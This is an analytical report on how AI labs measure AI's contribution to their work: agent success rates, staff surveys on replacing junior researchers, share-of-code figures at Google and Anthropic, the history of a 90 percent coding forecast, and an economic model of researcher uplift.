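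Success also varies with the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. A manager would expect a human intern who was good at one of these to have some competence at the other. The rates also apply only to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, whereas a job includes whatever work comes up. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate, which benefits OpenAI but isn't an improvement in the agents.

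### Fewer requests for help

OpenAI's most suggestive evidence of an effect is informal, more so than its other evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions and spent the time improving its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical-support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

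This evidence is about work that people have stopped doing, which agent-workdays and experiment counts can't measure. If agents now answer the questions, the specialists who used to answer them have gained time. But the infrastructure may instead have become more reliable, or researchers may be accepting poor answers from an agent without telling anyone. Comparing teams that got the agents at different times would help separate these explanations.

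OpenAI writes that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It names computing power as another limit and notes that its supply of computing grew while the number of experiments rose. It does say that the findings fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

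OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. Counting tokens could understate the agents' part in planning, since a decision to abandon a project fits into one sentence. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

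### Asking staff about replacement

In a survey for the April 2026 system card, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, a question much closer to what a job title suggests. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement. Four more gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding.

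With only 18 answers, one "yes" is compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27 percent of the staff holding that view, even if the 18 were a random sample. Anthropic also suspects that the numbers were too high. After its previous model release, it discussed the answers with respondents and the numbers went down, apparently because even people who work with these models every day had meant different things by "replacement". It did not repeat that step this time.

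Benchmarks don't cover most of the weaknesses that staff named: managing an ambiguous task over a week, understanding the organization's priorities, taste, and checking one's own work. Anthropic gives examples of the last. In one session, Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking for a fact check. In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row, and the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations. When the user asked for a test, a single API request answered the question.

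Anthropic's survey and OpenAI's announcement are compatible because they concern different models, five months apart, and set different standards. The same system could easily meet OpenAI's definition, which requires well-defined tasks and allows for direction, and still fail to replace anyone at Anthropic. People can also find a system very useful without believing that it could do a colleague's job. In a separate survey, Anthropic's staff typically estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

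Models that cannot do every part of the job can still be strong. In the customer post that repeats the 3.1 figure, OpenAI reports that one of its internal models has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Almost no human researcher, junior or senior, could do that. Employers define junior and senior roles by the order in which people usually acquire skills, and AI systems acquire them in a different order.

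### What a test of a job would need

A tester would first have to specify whose job the AI is being tested on, because "entry-level research engineer" means different work at different companies. The test should then draw its assignments from what those people did over several months, including vague requests and projects cancelled halfway. If the tester picks only assignments that are easy to write down and grade, the result will again show how well the AI does tasks, not whether it can do the whole job. Epoch AI's trial on its own employees' work avoids much of this problem, though on a small scale.

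The test must also set how much help the system may have. New employees need supervision too, so a fair test would compare hours of supervision rather than forbid it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that controlled human time. Participants randomly received one of two models, and each had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Both groups used models, and they worked on one well-defined task. A test of replacement would need to compare the system with recent hires doing the same assignments with the usual support, using graders who don't know who produced which work.

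Someone other than the developer should set the pass mark in advance, and the test needs enough assignments to support it. Suppose an employer wants to be 95 percent confident that a system does acceptable work at least 90 percent of the time. If each assignment is an independent trial, the system must pass 29 in a row, because a system that is right exactly 90 percent of the time would still pass 28 in a row slightly more than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052). Running 29 hour-long assignments is easy, but research assignments more typically take several weeks, which makes the test slow and expensive. The developer may well have released a newer model by the time it ends.

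Finally, the test would have to last long enough for early mistakes to surface. An error missed in the first week may turn out in the tenth to have spoiled everything built on it. A good employee would trace the error, tell the people affected and fix it. The tester would have to see whether the system can do the same, and record who takes responsibility if it can't. A colleague who has to repeat all the checks before accepting that responsibility is still doing part of the job.

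## Share-of-code figures: how they are counted and repeated

When companies put a number on AI's part in their own work, they often give the percentage of code that AI writes. Google's latest figure is 75 percent of new code. Anthropic's is more than 90 percent of *merged code*, the code that a company accepts into a shared codebase. A *share-of-code figure* looks more exact than a job title, but it is one count divided by another, and the company chooses what goes into each:

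share of AI-written code = code counted as AI-written / all code counted.

### The choices in the fraction

A company can count lines, characters or commits (sets of changes saved together under one description). An agent that renames a function throughout a large codebase may change thousands of lines in a few minutes, and if the company counts lines, all of them are attributed to the agent. If it counts commits, the renaming counts the same as a one-line fix that took a person two days to work out.

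The company must also decide which code to count. Researchers write many scripts that they run once, for instance to plot a result or convert a file, and never merge. People can leave these scripts to AI with little risk because nobody has to maintain them, so including them tends to raise AI's share. Engineers who talk about how much code they have written usually mean merged code. But counting only merged code leaves out much of what a researcher programs in a week, so neither choice is obviously wrong.

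AI systems also propose more code than engineers keep, so the numerator could be everything AI proposed, what engineers accepted, or what is still in the codebase some months later. Counting only the surviving code takes longest, but it excludes work that colleagues soon had to replace.

Share-of-code figures count lines from autocomplete and lines from agents equally as "AI-written". Autocomplete offers to finish the line an engineer is typing, so the engineer still decides, line by line, what the program does next. An agent is given a description of a task and may write whole files before anyone looks at them.

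A percentage for one engineer, one team or one product is weak evidence about a whole company, and averages can be calculated in more than one way. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. An average of individual answers gives someone who writes ten lines a week as much weight as someone who writes ten thousand. Dividing a company's AI-written lines by all its lines gives more weight to the people who write the most code, who may also be the heaviest users of AI.

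Someone then has to establish who wrote each line. Editing software can log which text came from an AI system, but code pasted from a chat window may look like any other code. If an engineer changes one word in a line that AI wrote, the line has two authors and the log may record only one. Sonar asked people instead, so its figure depends on their memory and on what they took "significantly" to mean. Researchers can also estimate authorship from the code itself. A study in *Science* did this for public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It estimated that AI had written about 29 percent of Python functions from the United States, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

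### One week of code, nine percentages

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A team of four engineers produces the following code in a week:

- Merged code: the engineers type 700 lines and accept 300 from autocomplete. Agents write 1,500. Ordinary software generates another 500, such as a list of the exact version of every library the program uses.
- Scripts run once: agents write 4,200 lines and the engineers type 300.
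- Rejected code: agents propose a further 1,000 lines, which the engineers turn down.
- Commits: of the 20 merged commits, 6 contain only agents' code, 9 mix typing with autocomplete, 3 contain only typed code and 2 come from ordinary software.

Over the next month, the team replaces 500 of the AI-written merged lines and 50 of the typed ones.

| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
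| Autocomplete's part of the merged code that engineers entered themselves | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Merged commits that contain only agents' code | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Agents' lines, out of all merged lines | 1,500 / 3,000 | 50% |
| Agents' and autocomplete's lines, out of all merged lines | 1,800 / 3,000 | 60% |
| The same lines a month later, leaving out ordinary software's output | 1,300 / 1,950 | 67% |
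| The same lines when merged, leaving out ordinary software's output | 1,800 / 2,500 | 72% |
| Merged commits that contain any AI-written code | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Merged and rejected lines, leaving out ordinary software's output | 2,800 / 3,500 | 80% |
| Merged lines and scripts, leaving out ordinary software's output | 6,000 / 7,000 | 86% |

An engineer on this team who worked only through agents could also truthfully report 100 percent. All these figures describe the same week and the same amount of work. A company that changed definitions without saying so could therefore seem to have made a year's progress in automation, and two companies that report very different percentages could be using AI to the same extent.

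People typed 700 of the 3,000 lines here, or 23 percent. A reader told that agents wrote 50 percent of the merged lines could also easily assume that people typed the other half.

### How Google counts

Google's published figures show the effect of changing the definition. In June 2024, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk of Google wrote that AI-based completion accounted for half of the characters in its engineers' code. They counted the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all characters accepted from those suggestions or typed, excluding pasted text. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI's share was more than a quarter of all new code, as McKenna (2024) reported in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*. "All new code" is a broader total than the characters that people type or accept in an editor, and the use of AI at Google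 had almost certainly not halved in four months.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* starts with Pichai's figure of 25 percent for October 2024, then gives 50 percent for fall 2025 and 75 percent for April 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, gives around 30 percent for 2025. Both 2025 figures can be right because the share was rising fast that year, which is one reason to include the month with any such figure.

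Google describes the 75 percent as code that AI generates and engineers approve. This excludes rejected suggestions, but the description doesn't specify the unit, how code generated by ordinary software is treated, or what happens when an engineer edits an AI's draft. Particle.news' *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google has not defined how it measures the share. The kind of AI behind the figure has also changed. In spring 2025, Pichai was talking about engineers accepting AI suggestions. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) quotes him as calling the workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. If AI first finished engineers' lines and now writes whole changes, the rise from 25 to 75 percent understates how much their work has changed.

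Semafor adds that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year, but Meta's target set a minimum share of engineers, which cannot be compared with Google's share of code. Meta wanted 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they commit. If all engineers committed equal amounts and the other 35 percent used no AI, the company could reach that target with AI writing about 49 percent of its code (0.65 × 0.75). It could also reach the target with a share far above 75 percent.

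Google has also estimated how much faster AI makes its engineers. In June 2025, Sundar Pichai said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) that AI had increased the company's engineering velocity by 10 percent, and he called that the more important metric. AI's share of new code was then around 30 percent. If AI had done 30 percent of all the engineers' work without taking any of their time, they would have become about 43 percent faster (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Google's own estimate was less than a quarter of that, which shows how much a company's figures for use and effect can differ. Some gap is to be expected, because engineers do much besides writing code and autocomplete mainly saves them typing. The 10 percent figure dates from before the agentic workflow, so it can't be used to estimate the speed-up that goes with the 75 percent figure.

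By October 2026 Pichai had stopped updating the share. When the host of the Big Technology Podcast asked him to update the old 25 percent figure, Pichai called the number "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every piece of code Google touches, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*, reports that the company now tracks productivity and quality. As an example, Pichai said that rollbacks, in which engineers undo a released change, had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model.

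Rollbacks reflect what a company cares about more closely than authorship does. But a four-week before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from everything else that changed, and some faults take longer than four weeks to appear. Pichai's reason for dropping the share-of-code figure is sound. If nearly every change passes through both an AI system and a person, there is no clear answer to who wrote it. Google's latest figure is still the 75 percent from April.

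### How Anthropic counts

Anthropic's June 2026 report gives Claude's share of code as more than 80 percent. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more because they included scripts and experimental code, which the report's figure leaves out.

The footnote gives two further reasons to regard the figure as conservative. The system that attributes lines to Claude misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that no person typed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that of every 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 85, ordinary software generated 7 and people typed 8. If the company attributed only 82 of Claude's lines to it, the published share would be 82 percent. Excluding the software-generated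 lines, Claude would have written 85 of the remaining 93, or 91 percent.

A rough check suggests that people typed much less than the remaining fifth. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude's share was tiny. If 10 to 20 percent of the new total was not attributed to Claude, that part equaled 0.8 to 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who direct agents for much of the day are unlikely to type as much as they did before, so ordinary software and unrecorded AI work probably produced much of the remainder.

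| | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published share | 75% | More than 80% |
| Code included | New code that engineers approved | Code merged to production |
| Unit | Not stated | Lines |
| AI systems credited | AI in general | Claude |
| The remainder | Not stated | Typed code, automatically generated code, and Claude's work that the records missed |

Anthropic's definition is clearer, but neither company has published enough for outsiders to repeat the count. The two percentages also can't be ranked. For instance, if Google excludes automatically generated code from its total and Anthropic includes it, the difference between the companies is larger than it looks. Other differences in method could reverse their order.

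### The 90 percent forecast, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published this definition more than a year after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much vaguer statement. In March 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the program should do and its overall design. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

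Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, collected this and later statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025. He notes that people often misreport the twelve-month forecast by leaving out the speaker's "may".

In September 2025, at the end of the six months, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people had thought his forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He was right to reject that test, because the forecast was about who writes the code, and these critics inferred a lack of use from the lack of one particular effect. Anyone who expects nine in ten engineers to lose their jobs is assuming that engineers only write code and that the company wants no more software than before.

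But the complaint doesn't rebut a critic who counted lines. A range that starts at 70 percent can't confirm a forecast of 90 percent, as Greenblatt also objects. Amodei did specify that he meant code at Anthropic, which made the claim easier to check but much narrower than one about "the code".

In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff restated this as 90 percent of all code at Anthropic. Amodei then said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. The company-wide share could therefore be well below 90 percent. For example, if half of a company's code came from teams at 90 percent and half from teams at 30 percent, AI would write 60 percent of the total.

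Amodei dropped the qualifier and restored it within a few seconds, but several articles reported only the unqualified version. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists much, since Amodei had called the claim absolutely true and never clearly withdrew it.

Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and about 50 percent across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic's June 2026 footnote later supported part of his explanation by confirming that its leaders' higher figures included scripts and experimental code.

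He also stated his rules for judging the forecast, which Amodei had not done. He excluded code that AI systems generate during their own training and data that they generate for training other models. He included code that nobody would have written without AI, such as an extra web page for viewing experiment results, as long as it was the sort of thing an employee might have written. By this standard, a company can reach 90 percent without its employees writing any less code. If they keep writing 100 lines a week and AI adds 900 that they would never have got round to, AI's share is 90 percent.

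### From one engineer's 100 percent to a company's

In January 2026 the claimed share rose to 100 percent. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months, without even small manual edits. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon made the same claim about his own code. Each claim covers one person's work, so the figure for either company could be much lower. However, Cherny also extended his claim to all of Anthropic, where he put the share at "pretty much 100%".

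An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that AI writes 70 to 90 percent of the code company-wide, and about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code itself. The article reports all of these numbers with their scope, but "their code" in its headline can mean the engineers' own code or their companies' code. The article's web address uses the second, incorrect meaning, with AI writing 100 percent of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *Anthropic, OpenAI Engineers Say AI Now Writes 100% of Their Code* went on to describe the change across Anthropic as "nearly universal", based on Cherny's remark.

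Fortune (2026) was more careful in February, when it reported that Cherny no longer wrote code himself and gave the company's range of 70 to 90 percent in the next sentence. In June, Cherny told a conference that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", according to Fortune (2026). This claim covers only one product, and the team that makes it has the most reason to build everything with it.

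Anthropic's report appeared in the same month and gave a lower figure than the one its chief executive had called absolutely true eight months earlier. AI use had grown in the meantime, but the definition had become stricter. The report included a date, a restriction to merged code, and a rule for attribution, which had dropped out of the claims of 90 and 100 percent. Later writers kept most of these qualifiers. For instance, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the 80 percent as a share of approved code and gives the month.

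*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic as reporting that the share of its merged code written by Claude had also passed 90 percent as of November 2026.

How wrong the original forecast was depends on whose code it was about. It was badly wrong about software in general. Most of the period it covered falls in 2025, when Sonar's respondents put AI's share at 42 percent, even with "significantly assisted" code included. If the forecast was about merged code at Anthropic, it was too early. The official figure crossed 90 percent between May and November 2026, eight to fourteen months after Amodei's outer limit of six months. Greenblatt had expected this nine to fifteen months after the forecast, which was probably also somewhat early, although gaps in Anthropic's records make the exact month uncertain. Anyone who took the missed deadline as a sign that the share would not get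 near 90 percent for many years was further off than Amodei or Greenblatt.

Incentives may explain why the qualifiers that tended to disappear were ones that made the claims weaker. Greenblatt points out that Amodei had reason to want his forecast to look correct and AI progress to look fast. Anthropic and Google both sell coding tools, as do the employers of the engineers who reported 100 percent. Journalists get a better headline from 100 percent than from a range. These incentives don't make the figures false, and the later count supports the trend that the speakers described, but they are a reason to prefer a written definition to a remark in an interview. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic publish the share in an official document, with details of what it included, because companies check such documents more carefully. The June footnote does much of what Greenblatt suggested.

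Incentives can also affect the share itself. Employees of a company that makes a coding agent may use it wherever they can, both to learn how to work with it and to find its faults. This raises the percentage even on tasks where writing the code by hand would have been as quick.

### What a well-defined share establishes

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence that its staff now leave most of the writing of production code to AI, and did not at the beginning of 2025. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80 percent fifteen months later. Gaps in attribution could shift either number by some percentage points, but they can't plausibly account for a change of that size.

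The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how closely people supervise it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* sets the code figure beside another of Anthropic's measures, the proportion of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That proportion rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The two figures have different denominators, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that people are still closely involved in much of the work in which AI writes the code. By a looser standard, Anthropic estimates that AI at least collaborates in more than 90 percent of the work, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. A speaker could therefore describe the same company as more than 90 percent or about a quarter automated, depending on the standard.

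*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites the code share to support a broader claim, that the leading companies are close to fully handing off the execution of AI R&D work. The share covers only code, so this claim needs other evidence. The paper also mentions AI systems that generate and filter training data, and that supply the feedback from which other models learn.

An engineer who did nothing but write code would be ten times as fast if AI wrote 90 percent of it without taking any human time. Greenblatt guessed that at 90 percent the gain for Anthropic's engineers would be less than twofold, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader of his post expected at least a fourfold gain. The reader objected that engineers answer for the quality of the code they merge, so Greenblatt's guess would mean that the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen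 a great deal.

The objection has some force, since review should keep out most bad code, but code can be good without being worth much. A tool for viewing results can be free of errors, pass review and save its users only five minutes a month. The engineer may have been right to ask for it, because it took almost no effort to make, but the company would still have gained very little from several hundred lines. A fourfold gain is also hard to reach if writing code is only part of the job. If an engineer spends half the week on it, the gain could not exceed twofold even if AI did all the coding instantly, unless AI also sped up the other half. By 2026 AI was also helping with debugging, review and experiments, so Greenblatt's guess from 2025 shouldn't be applied to the present. Settling the argument between him and his reader would require knowing how engineers spend their time and what the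 extra code is worth, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure either.

People may use a tool heavily and still find that it gets in their way. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reports complaints from Google staff that AI is bad at coding and makes their work harder. Memes are a poor sample of opinion, since satisfied employees have less reason to make them. But the complaints don't conflict with the 75 percent figure, because a count of AI-written code includes code that took an engineer longer to correct than it would have taken to write by hand.

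The share will also become less informative as it approaches 100 percent. A rise from 90 to 99 percent would mean that people typed one line in a hundred instead of one in ten. If they already spend most of their day instructing the model and reviewing its output, this might save them hardly any time. A better model could halve the time they spend on instructions and review without changing the share of AI-written code.

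## From more code to more research

If AI writes a share *f* of the code, people have only 1 − *f* left to write, so the work might seem to go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. By this formula, Anthropic's share of more than 80 percent would mean a more than fivefold gain in productivity, and the gain would be infinite for Boris Cherny, who reported that AI wrote 100 percent of his code.

The published *f* is a share of the lines of code produced now that AI is available, including code that people would never have spent their own time on. The formula would be right if *f* were instead the share of people's working time before AI that AI has since taken over, without using any of their time. For example, someone who needed 40 hours for a job and can now leave 32 of them to AI finishes in 8 hours, five times as fast.

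Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, illustrates this last problem with an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. Suppose you now spend 1 percent of your income on things made of gold. You would never have bought that much gold at the old price, because steel or bronze would have done. Valuing your purchases at the old price therefore overstates the gain. They would have cost your entire income, which makes the invention seem to have doubled what you can afford. Similarly, an engineer may ask an agent for 2,000 lines of code that she would not have thought worth a morning of her own time.

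In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of its pull requests (proposed changes to the codebase) as written by AI. Under the formula, output should have risen tenfold, but the average active developer submitted only 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. Pull requests also became longer, but they estimate that the number of lines changed per developer rose only about 2.2-fold.

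### Eight times as much code

Output per person is a better starting point than AI's share, because it compares the same count before and after AI. Anthropic's June 2026 report describes an eightfold rise but gives more than one baseline. The opening compares the code engineers ship per quarter "today" with what they shipped from 2021 to 2025. The main text compares the code the typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the 2024 figure. It adds that lines merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so 2024 alone and all four years together give the same baseline.

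Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output had begun to climb. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analyzed the figures in July 2026, puts the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level. If no earlier quarter of 2025 was higher, and every quarter counts equally, the average for 2021 to 2025 was at most 1.3 times that level. Eight times the 2024 figure would then be between 6 and 8 times the five-year average. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024 as the baseline, which fits the main text.

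He also notes that the eightfold figure is a mean, so it doesn't describe the median contributor, though the report uses the phrase "the typical engineer". Suppose 100 engineers used to write equal amounts of code. If 90 of them now write twice as much and the other 10 write 62 times as much, the mean has risen eightfold while the median has only doubled.

Anthropic opens its report with this figure as an example of AI speeding up AI development, but later calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

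In *Programmer "Productivity"*, the economist Brad DeLong accepts that Anthropic's programmers are writing a lot more code but doubts that this is the right thing to count. He retells a probably apocryphal story in which IBM measured its contribution to joint projects with Microsoft by the lines its teams had written, while Microsoft was prouder of the code it had refactored, meaning reorganized without changing what it does. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 100 clear ones has done useful work, but by a count of new lines she contributed less than a colleague who wrote the 500.

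### Kwa's model

Kwa asked what the eightfold rise implies about research. He estimated researcher *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises researchers' productivity. He defined it as how many times faster all researchers would have to work at everything, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. This sense of uplift is also called *serial labor acceleration*.

He begins with the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. The inputs here are code and all other research work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

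research output = (code)^*b* × (other work)^(1 − *b*).

The exponent *b* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI helps with nothing except code. Under this formula, researchers get the most done by dividing their time as they did before, so the amount of other work stays the same. If they produce *M* times as much code, the uplift *U* is

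*U* = *M*^*b* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Each doubling of the code raises research output by about 41 percent, and an eightfold rise is three doublings.

The answer depends heavily on *b*, which Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the uplift is 2; if they spent a fifth, it is about 1.5. According to an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, writing code is about 20 percent of a software developer's job, and debugging could add another 10 to 20 points. Anthropic's researchers may have spent more time on code than that, but the company's report gives no figure.

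### Complements and substitutes

Cobb–Douglas also assumes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because either will do. In research, if the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1 percent relative to other work, researchers use about σ percent more code relative to other work. For example, a researcher can replace some thinking with code by having an agent build and run ten versions of an experiment instead of working out which one is most promising.

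Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. For other values, Kwa uses a more general formula,

*U* = [*b* × *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where *g* is how many times as much code a researcher produces in an hour of coding with AI. Anthropic hasn't published *g*, but it has published *M*. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, the two are linked:

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1).

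The case σ = 2 can be solved by hand. The first formula becomes *U* = 0.5*g* + 0.5, and the second becomes 8 = *g*²/*U*. Together they give *g*² = 4*g* + 4, so *g* is about 4.8 and *U* about 2.9. Kwa's results for a range of values are:

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour (*g*) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
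| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements (σ below 1), researchers move time from coding to other work. They can produce eight times as much code in less time only if AI has made coding extremely fast, and the hours this frees raise research output a good deal. If the two are substitutes (σ above 1), researchers move time into coding. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from the extra hours, so AI must have raised code output per hour by less.

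This cancellation depends on *M*, the multiple by which code output per person has grown, being close to 8. Kwa shows that near σ = 1, the effect of a change in σ on the uplift is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*. This expression is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when *M* is 8. If code output per person reached 30 times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

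The eightfold rise also sets a lower bound on σ. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because even researchers who spent no time coding could only double their other work. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to assume that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold and that researchers still spend more than 17 percent of their time on it, and infers that σ is at least 0.5.

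The inference assumes that researchers write only as much code as is worth their time. Someone who thinks code is a poor substitute for thought could instead conclude from the eightfold rise that much of the new code wasn't worth writing, and the line count is consistent with both views.

Data on other programmers partly support the sceptic. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. After developers began using agents that work alongside them, the number of lines they changed rose by 741 percent (to 8.4 times the earlier level), almost the same as Anthropic's increase. Their pull requests rose by 65 percent, and their releases of packaged software by only 20 percent.

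Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort that goes into the next. Combined with their other estimates, this means that if people put no more effort into the next stage and AI didn't help with it, even unlimited code would raise that stage's output by at most about 59 percent.

Their elasticity can't simply replace σ in Kwa's model. It concerns successive stages of making software, and the calculation keeps human effort fixed, whereas Kwa's model lets researchers move their time to where it is most useful. Researchers can also learn a lot from an experiment whose code they never release. So the 20 percent figure shows that lines of code can rise eightfold with only a small rise in finished work, but it doesn't estimate research uplift.

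### Are the new lines worth as much as the old ones?

The estimate of 2.8 treats every line as equally valuable. Kwa doubts this and tests several ways in which it could be wrong.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than high-stakes code, such as code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa models this by assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes code 22.6-fold, it speeds up high-stakes code 2.8-fold. If low-stakes code took up 30 to 90 percent of coding time before AI, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

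AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose the tasks on which open-source developers could use AI. Ten developers completed tasks of both kinds, and their pull requests had 1.22 to 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and divides 8 by it to get 4.4. This gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 in the version with high-stakes and low-stakes code.

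He doubts that wordier code accounts for more than about a factor of two. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and by his account the newer models are not much wordier, so most of that rise must have another cause. But he concedes that code could become more bloated as work speeds up, because researchers who no longer have time to read their code won't notice.

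Greenblatt's objection that AI makes low-value code easy to produce applies here too. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Cunningham compares such work to a Cadillac that suddenly costs as much as a Toyota. People buy it, but they gain much less than the old price difference.

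By Kwa's reasoning, this code is worth at least 4 percent as much as core code that would take equally long to write by hand. Most people at METR are less than 25 times as fast with AI on the tasks that produce it. Someone who spends an hour on such a task gives up an hour of core work, so the result should be worth at least that hour, even if it would have taken 25 hours by hand.

Anthropic has found that 8.6 percent of tasks in Claude Code are fixes for minor annoyances that people say they would typically put off. The figure covers only one kind of low-priority work, and small fixes can add up to a real saving, so it doesn't show how much of the new code is worth having. Some code, such as a new product feature, may also be valuable to the company without advancing research. Kwa notes that if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research, Anthropic's research would have sped up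 less than he estimated.

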